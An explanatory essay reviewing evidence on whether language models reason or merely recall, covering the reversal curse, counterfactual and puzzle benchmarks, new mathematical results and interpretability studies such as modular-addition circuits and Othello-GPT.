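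Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these output-probability tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so whether the gap persists in current models is unknown. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), one of two recent papers that come close, tested a method of generating instructions for models. The method helped more with rare shifts than with common ones, possibly because the instructions covered what to do at the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the difficulty was a faulty step that a reminder could fix.

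In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models, including several from 2026, to count identical items. Every model whose limit they could measure lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Beyond that point, many wrong answers were round numbers. This looks like an effect of how common round numbers are in text, but Dai and Fan didn't compare the answers with how often each number is written, and people also give round numbers when they estimate. Another common error doesn't fit this explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, and there is no reason to think that 247, for example, is much more common in writing than 347. Turning reasoning on made no difference to the median limit.

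### The reversal curse

The order in which a text states a fact can also determine whether a model can retrieve it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to answer questions that went from B to A. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the models then couldn't answer who had composed it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that one group of invented people always appeared name first and another always description first. When the question reversed the order, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

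GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. According to Berglund and colleagues, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. The likely reason is that few texts mention the parent first. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) adds that the problem may have gone unnoticed because the internet contains most common facts in both orders.

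Berglund and colleagues also found that a model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it can make the inference but fails to retrieve the fact from its training. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after "A is". Probability theory does not imply that this also raises the probability of A after "B is", because those are different strings. People may have trouble reciting the alphabet backwards for a similar reason, although Berglund and colleagues left open whether people suffer from the reversal curse.

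Later work mostly supports this reading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of facts and concluded that the curse comes from learning text left to right, not from failing to understand inverse relations. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training objective for Llama and gained about 70 percentage points on one reversed task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that, when testing for the curse, swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid reversal, because "Mary is Tom's mother" implies that Tom is Mary's child, not that Tom is Mary's mother.

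The curse is therefore good evidence about how models store facts but weak evidence about whether they reason. It can still make a model fail at a problem it could otherwise solve, because the model can't retrieve a fact it needs halfway through.

### People are swayed by content too

Expectations also affect how people reason. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Ku and colleagues describe a long-standing finding that people are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and report that language models have the same bias.

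Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared the mistakes of people and models. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of which had open weights. In one question, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The intended answer is "colder", but both people and models tended to choose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

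People answered 71% of the questions correctly on average. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model whose answers matched theirs best, was right 61% of the time, and the kinds of question that were hard for people were mostly hard for the model too (r = 0.89). Small changes to irrelevant details had large effects. For example, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People in a second group who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and even defended their answers, so carelessness doesn't explain these mistakes.

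The models' answers still helped predict people's accuracy after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for GPT-2's surprisal, so common wording doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes either.

In some of the open models, Studdiford and Lupyan also identified attention heads that responded mainly to content, such as whether Ali was near a painting or a mountain, and others that responded mainly to the relation being tested, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

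Part of this result is unsurprising, because people's answers vary with the content, so a model that can no longer register the content will match them less well, however it reaches its answers. But switching off the content heads also reduced accuracy more, which is better evidence for their conclusion. They accept that models also represent abstract relations, since they found heads that do.

Some of the human answers may also not have been mistakes. Readers of a story that mentions soup and then a stove are likely to assume that Ali is heating the soup, and people heat stew on a stove more often than coffee. Someone who answers "warmer" may have made a sensible guess about what the writer left out. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the questions are somewhat ambiguous.

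The strongest models' answers resembled people's less because these models avoided many of the common mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people.

### Biased reasoning or none

If sensitivity to content proves that a model doesn't reason, it proves the same about people. This answers a general argument from mistakes, but it doesn't cover every mistake. McCoy and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, though they suspect that people would be less affected by how common a task is. A person with a pencil who can decode a shift of 3 can surely decode a shift of 2. Unlike the stew question, GPT-4's failure on a shift of 2 is evidence that it lacked a general method for the task when it answered directly.

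GPT-4 may still have been able to follow a method that someone supplied. In another of the eleven tasks, it had to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. It got no sentences right, and the median sentence had 18 wrong characters. When the prompt listed what every letter should become, GPT-4 got 12% of the sentences right and the median fell to 4 wrong characters.

There are two possible explanations for a model's low score on improbable answers when it partly knows a cipher, as GPT-4 does rot-13. The model may decode letter by letter and then replace an improbable result with a more probable one. Or it may have stored the coded forms of many words and guess the rest from context. In either case, it would often decode "owl" as "own".

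Random strings of letters would help to show whether a model relies on a stored vocabulary or a letter-by-letter method. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks models which shift produced a random string. Since every shift is equally plausible, any consistent preference must come from the model. Researchers could instead tell the model the shift and ask it to decode the string. A stored vocabulary would not help with "qzkfp", but a letter-by-letter method should get most of the letters right, at rare shifts as well as common ones.

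Researchers could also compare words that are equally unexpected in a sentence but whose coded forms appear on forums more or less often. A model that decodes letters should do equally well on all of them, while a model that recalls words should do better on the ones people have often put into code.

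## Behavioural tests that separate recall from reasoning

A random string like "qzkfp" makes a good decoding test because recall and reasoning should produce different results. Any test of reasoning needs this property, however hard people find the test. Researchers have tried to separate the two in several ways, but each has a confound, another difference that could produce the same result.

| Design | What recall predicts | What reasoning predicts | Main confound |
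|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule | The answer to the familiar version | Nearly the same accuracy as before | The new rule may be harder, or common in text as well |
| Change names or numbers | Lower accuracy than on the published problem | The same accuracy | The new numbers may be harder to work with |
| Make the problem longer | Failure beyond the lengths found in training text | A decline that matches the rate of slips per step | Limits on the length of the answer |
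| Invent new rules | Accuracy no better than guessing | Accuracy well above guessing | Practice on similar tests, or an unintended shortcut |
| Use a problem nobody had solved when the model was trained | No solution | A solution at least sometimes | Many attempts combined with a good checker |

### Changing one rule

Arithmetic in base 9 is a simple example of a changed rule. Its digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

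1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100. To check this in base 10, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7, or 25, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2, or 56. They add up to 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. A model that recalls the familiar base-10 sum will answer 89, which isn't a base-9 number because it contains the digit 9. A sum like 12 + 13 would be a poor test because the answer is 25 in both bases, so a model that ignored the instructions would still get it right.

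*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on this and ten other counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. GPT-4, the best of the four, got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but 23.4% right in base 9. Asking it to work step by step helped a little. The table shows some of its step-by-step scores.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version |
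|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule about numbers is inverted | 100% | 61% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

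Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 could hardly do the changed version at all.

A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of its failure at addition. Without step-by-step work, GPT-4 scored 82% on addition in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Difficulty doesn't explain this gap well, because base 8 is no easier than base 9 for someone who knows how carrying works. McCoy and colleagues found the same frequency effect with ciphers.

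But GPT-4 can't have been reciting all its base-10 sums, because it got 83% of four-digit ones right and there are far too many of those to memorise. It had probably learned a method of addition that worked in base 10 and mostly failed in other bases. Wu and colleagues say much the same about their results in general, writing that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt also raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 39% to 88%, so it already had much of the ability but didn't use it when given only the instruction.

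A changed rule can also be familiar to the model. PaLM 2, a Google model, was better at placing objects on a map when north and south were swapped (95%) than when they weren't (84%). Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some plotting software has a vertical axis that runs downwards. They didn't test people, who might do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry.

All these models date from 2023. In 2024, o1 joined the second letters of words almost as accurately as the first letters, whereas GPT-4 had done very badly when the rule was changed in this way. So the weakness that Wu and colleagues found doesn't apply to language models in general.

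### New names, new numbers and a few small kiwis

Changing the numbers in a published problem tests for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) takes 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and presents 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also makes some questions longer and adds an irrelevant remark to others.

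| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. GPT-4o showed no drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops. But with only 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% could easily score anywhere from 91% to 99%. Desi Ivanova and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and found that the drops weren't statistically significant once they allowed for it. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, though they prefer their own. The new versions also had slightly more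 three-digit answers, although the models they checked could add numbers of that size almost perfectly.

The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question includes the remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

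Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training text, where a number in a school problem nearly always has a use. This is plausible, particularly because some of the models still made the mistake after being shown eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Some errors are understandable, though, because a reader may assume that a teacher mentions something for a reason. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and it isn't obvious that the donation should be ignored. Giving the same questions to schoolchildren would show how many of the mistakes are specific to models.

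Adding the remark is a better test than changing the numbers because the two hypotheses' predictions differ more when the remark is added. o1-preview reached the right answer despite the remark more than three times in four. A system that turned every number into an arithmetic operation should have done much worse.

The most suggestive sign of contamination is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. People scored higher in 2025, so that year's questions may have been easier, but the models did worse on them. The 2025 questions had been public for less time, so they were less likely to be in the training text. The researchers decided that published mathematics was too hard to control and used puzzles instead.

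### Longer puzzles

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, while the rules and the method stay the same. A program checked every move.

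All the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at around eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less before answering, even though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

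However, we would also expect a sudden collapse from a model that can apply the method but makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it gets about one move in 370 wrong, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects the mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

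The slip rate is invented, but any constant rate gives a similar curve. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same idea of compounding errors to link a puzzle's difficulty to the length of its solution, which grows at different rates in different puzzles. For example, moving coloured checkers past each other takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, while rearranging blocks takes a number of moves roughly proportional to the number of blocks. Slips also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains nothing from being told it.

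A constant rate of slips can't explain all the errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. At a constant rate, the extra disks should have made no difference to when it first went wrong. It also solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues think larger versions of the river puzzle may be rarer on the web, which would be evidence that the model relies on recall.

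The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, for which Claude Opus did most of the writing. It makes three main objections:

- The models may have chosen to stop. In someone else's repeat of the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, so the limit itself can't explain a collapse at eight or nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have.
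- Some of the river puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. There is no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures there as failures to reason.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always got it right. But Lawsen ran only a few trials.

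The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and those results should be thrown out. The program is much weaker evidence because a model could easily recall it. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and many textbooks include its solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested two of these objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so length was no longer a problem. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which counts against the idea that the models were merely saving space. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks and often repeated cycles of legal moves.

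On river puzzles that do have solutions, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the length of a solution alone is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

I would expect a person with pencil and paper to make slips on a 255-move puzzle too, but to notice many of them. 

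The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures. The experiments don't show whether the models applied a general method badly or relied on examples that didn't cover the longer procedures.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the fault. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but he cited no new test on the puzzles. Anyone can run one, because the puzzles are easy to generate and a program can check the answers. The test should include only solvable puzzles and record where the first mistake in each occurs. A constant error rate would suggest a general method, while a sharp failure at puzzle sizes that are rare in text would suggest recall.

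### Right answers by the wrong rule

Models can also pass a test in a way its designers didn't intend. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, tested reasoning models on visual analogy puzzles. The models did very well, but Quanta Magazine reports they could do so using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the general ideas the puzzles were designed to test.

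Here is an invented example of how that can happen. A puzzle shows several grids of coloured shapes, each paired with a second grid in which only one shape remains. The intended rule is to keep the largest shape. The model receives each grid with the colours coded as numbers, and in all the examples the largest shape happens to have the highest number. A model that keeps the shape with the highest number will answer correctly without using the intended rule. To detect this, the tester needs a grid in which the largest shape has a low number.

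If a model uses a shortcut of this kind on a new puzzle, it has found a rule that fits the examples and applied it to a new grid, so it isn't recalling the answer. The Santa Fe result is therefore better evidence that models miss the ideas people would use than that they compute nothing new. It also makes high scores on such puzzles hard to interpret, since an unintended rule may stop working when the puzzles change.

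In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who, like language models, can't explain how they reached an answer. The horse that seemed to do arithmetic is again a warning. People found out what it was doing by changing the conditions of the test, not by setting it harder sums.

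ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes shortcuts and recall less useful by withholding the rules. It puts the model in small environments that resemble video games, and the model has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

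The March scores are a good reason to doubt that earlier models' exam results reflected an ability to handle new problems. By the same standard, the November scores are good evidence that newer models can discover rules they haven't been told.

Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games, and eight months is long enough to do a lot of that. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups also shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. If that software made the difference, the 1% in March may have understated what the models could do. Testing models on a new kind of game, unlike any that developers could have trained them on, would help to separate a general ability to explore from skill at this particular test.

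### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model answers correctly over repeated tries, while most tests count how often it is right. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. To pass a group, a model must answer each of the four questions four times and get all 16 answers right.

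The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed an average of only 86% of the groups. The drop looks large because passing a group requires 16 correct answers, which magnifies small error rates. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of the groups. These models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

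The pattern of those mistakes is more informative than the totals. A model that lacked a skill should fail all four questions in a group. But in most of the groups where one of the 12 best models made a mistake, only one of the four questions caused it. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, and few had trouble with the other three. So the models usually had the skill, but something about a particular picture or wording made them fail. This pattern is hard to explain if the models had either a complete general method or no method at all.

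Most of the failures have little to do with reasoning. Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and estimated that 73% were errors of visual perception. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions, including ones that require the model to follow an arbitrary rule and ignore what the words mean. That is much better than GPT-4 did in base 9, though the tasks are different.

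Recall still causes some mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes occurred in less than 1% of all tries, but only some of the questions had a familiar version, so the rate on those must be higher. People make this mistake too. When Kelly and colleagues asked people about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

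Reducing the models' reasoning effort affected some questions much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from high to low effort, its score fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and symbolic groups, but only from 70% to 67% on visual groups. The theory of transformers would lead us to expect this if the symbolic questions need several steps in sequence and the visual ones mostly need the model to see the picture more accurately. A model that simply recalled the answers to the symbolic questions should have needed the extra steps less.

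The scores don't measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They also kept a group of questions only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly. People answered those original questions correctly 91% of the time, but they didn't have to repeat their answers 16 times. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

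### Mathematics that nobody had done

Contamination isn't a worry if nobody knew the answer when the model was trained. Two results from 2026 are of this kind.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, which happens when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for every positive ε it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Quanta Magazine describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot.

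The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

has an inverse that is also a polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for F it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. To refute it, one needs a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place. By July 2026 someone had found one in three dimensions with the help of Anthropic's model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

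These results rule out the simplest form of recall, since there was no solution to remember. They are also hard to explain by a shortcut of the Santa Fe kind. A model can pick the right grid for the wrong reason, but each step of a valid proof has to follow logically, and a counterexample has to work. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. The rediscoveries are weaker evidence of reasoning, because those solutions could have been in the training text.

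Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is harder to rule out, because a new proof can consist largely of known techniques, as most proofs by people do. Writing such a proof still requires picking techniques that fit together and adapting them to the problem. If retrieval can do that for a problem that had been open for 80 years, it does much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

Search combined with checking is a more serious alternative. A program that generates candidates and a checker that rejects the bad ones can find new mathematics without any insight. A rough calculation shows how far blind search would get with the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial of degree at most three in three variables has 20 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 60. If each coefficient can be any whole number from −2 to 2, there are

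5⁶⁰ ≈ 8.7 × 10⁴¹

maps to try. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need around 28 million billion years. This family is only an illustration, and it may not contain a counterexample at all, but larger families would take even longer.

A successful search therefore has to be guided. Suppose one in 300 of a model's suggestions worked. The checker would reject the other 299, but the model would have done far more to narrow the search, by reducing it from 10⁴¹ candidates to a few hundred. People also search and check, and if the model uses what it learned from one failed attempt to choose the next, it is combining intermediate results, as reasoning requires.

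It still matters which part of a system produced a result. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs, so its results are evidence about the model and Lean together. Bubeck says that OpenAI's unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean. OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, which two experts produced with another OpenAI model, so outsiders can't count the dead ends or see how the model recovered from them.

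Published successes also leave out the failures. Feng and colleagues' mathematics agent, for example, found new solutions to only 0.7% of the Erdős problems it tried. A model that could only recall finished solutions would find no new ones, so even this low rate is evidence that the agent does more than that. But the rate matters for judging whether a model has a dependable general ability or succeeds only when a problem happens to suit the techniques it knows.

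### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers can test the claim that language models only recall by giving them rules that a computer generates at test time. For example, a program can fill a table of five rows and five columns with five made-up symbols, placing all five in each column in random order. The model gets the table and a chain of symbols. Its task is to look up the entry in the first symbol's row and the second symbol's column, then use that entry as the row and the next symbol as the column, and so on to the end of the chain. There are about 25 billion possible tables, and each allows an enormous number of chains, so hardly any of these questions can have appeared in training.

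A model that relied on remembered answers would be right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. A model that followed the table and slipped once in 1,000 lookups would get about 90% of chains of 100 right, and nearly 40% of chains of 1,000. Because each column contains every symbol once, an early mistake would hardly ever cancel out. Testers could run the same chains with and without written steps, and give the shorter ones to people. The latest models' scores on symbolic questions suggest that they would do well with written steps. If they did, it would be unreasonable to keep saying that they only recall.

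Someone could reply that following a table takes little intelligence, and that models still rely on recall when they have to decide what to do. To test that, mathematicians could choose 200 problems that nobody has solved, after the developer has finished training the model. They would publish the list, the number of attempts allowed and each side's predictions before starting, and report every failure afterwards. This would meet Gilestro's condition that the standard be fixed in advance. Several versions of the system would then work on the same problems with the same amount of computing power:

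- the model alone
- the model with a proof checker
- the checker with a conventional search program in place of the model
- the checker with a program that retrieves and recombines passages from published proofs

If the conventional search program solved about as many problems as the model, search and checking would be enough to explain the results. If the retrieval program solved about as many, it would be a working example of Kambhampati's hypothesis. If the model solved many more than either program, including problems that experts judged to be unlike anything in the literature, the remaining sceptics would need to name a kind of recall that predicts this result and that the retrieval program lacks.

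## What has been found inside the models

A model that reasons and a program that retrieves old solutions might solve the same problems, but they would do different calculations. Researchers can look for those calculations directly, because they can record every number a neural network computes and change any of them partway through a run.

### Reading information and changing it

At each layer, a transformer produces numbers called activations. Researchers can use a probe, like the ones for grammaticality, to read information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

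If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A mechanic can judge how hard an engine is working from the temperature of the exhaust pipe, but heating the pipe won't make the car go faster. A complicated probe might also compute something that the model never computed. Researchers often check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and comparing the results.

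To find out whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They can erase something from the activations (ablation), copy in activations from a run on a different text (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). Millière and Buckner argue that activity represents something only if it both carries information about that thing and guides what the system does. They cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

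Researchers can also use causal interventions to explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies the subject as plural. If changing the activations to represent a singular subject corrects the verb, the model can probably match verbs to subjects but encoded this subject incorrectly.

### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have almost completely explained one very small network, which does addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through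 the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds two numbers, a and b:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πk/113 times the number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The constant k sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
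2. It combines the two angles using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results to get a score for each answer.

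A single value of k would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 8 × 14 = 112 steps out of 113, almost a full circle, so it scores nearly as high as the correct one. The other values of k separate these two answers. For simplicity, this table gives all five values equal weight.

| k | Correct answer | Wrong by 1 | Wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
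| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the contribution of any one of the five values made the loss much higher, and removing all five reduced the network to guessing. Removing everything except those five cut the already tiny loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the formulas they had inferred, and its accuracy didn't change.

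The network was also changing its method before its test scores improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it got no better at new sums. But over the same period, when Nanda and colleagues removed the five values, its performance on the training sums suffered more and more, so it was coming to rely on rotation even for answers it had memorised. A behavioural test would have shown only memorisation. The memorised answers faded later, because training constantly pushed the weights to be small and the rotation method worked with smaller weights. Networks trained without this or a similar pressure never learned to do new sums.

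This is clear evidence that training on examples can replace recall with a general algorithm. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different kind of mechanism for solving the same problem.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm by analysing it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messy method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, and so is 2 × 6 = 12.

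### A board that nobody showed the model

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without the rules or any information about the board. In new games, the move the model assigned the highest probability was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

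Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the model finish its calculation. They checked the moves it ranked highest against the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those boards can't have appeared in its training data, so the model can't have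 memorized which moves to make on them.

The earlier linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe can easily read this classification, and simple vector arithmetic can edit the model's representation of the board. So when a probe finds nothing, the model may still represent the information in a form the researchers didn't test for.

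Gilestro counts world models like this one as evidence against crude claims that language models only mimic. This is fair for Othello-GPT, which keeps track of the state of the board and uses it to choose moves, even though the board never appears in its training text. But its method for working out the board seems to be messy. Millière and Buckner report that later analysis found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict and whose results the model combines. They also know of no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one.

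### From Dallas to Austin

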